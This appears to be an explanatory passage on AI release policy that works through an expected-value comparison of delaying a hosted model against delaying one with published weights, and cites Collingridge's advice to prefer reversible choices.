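Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and that delaying its release for six months would forgo $2 billion of benefits if it is safe. The expected cost of the delay is 0.95 × $2 billion, or $1.9 billion. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, officials could have it switched off at the first sign of trouble, so the delay might prevent only $3 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The expected gain is 0.05 × $3 billion, or $150 million, so it is better to allow the release and watch closely. If the developer publishes the weights,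 nobody can withdraw the model, and the preventable harm might be $60 billion. The expected gain rises to $3 billion, which exceeds the cost and justifies waiting.

Nobody can estimate the 5% with much confidence, and a small change could reverse the second result. At 3%, the expected gain from restricting the open model would be $1.8 billion, slightly less than the cost. The decision about the hosted model depends much less on this estimate, because officials can correct a mistake.

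Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily reverse, and learning from small mistakes before they become large ones. An AI developer could follow this advice by offering a model only through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Researchers who need the weights, and companies that want to keep their data on their own machines, would have to wait.
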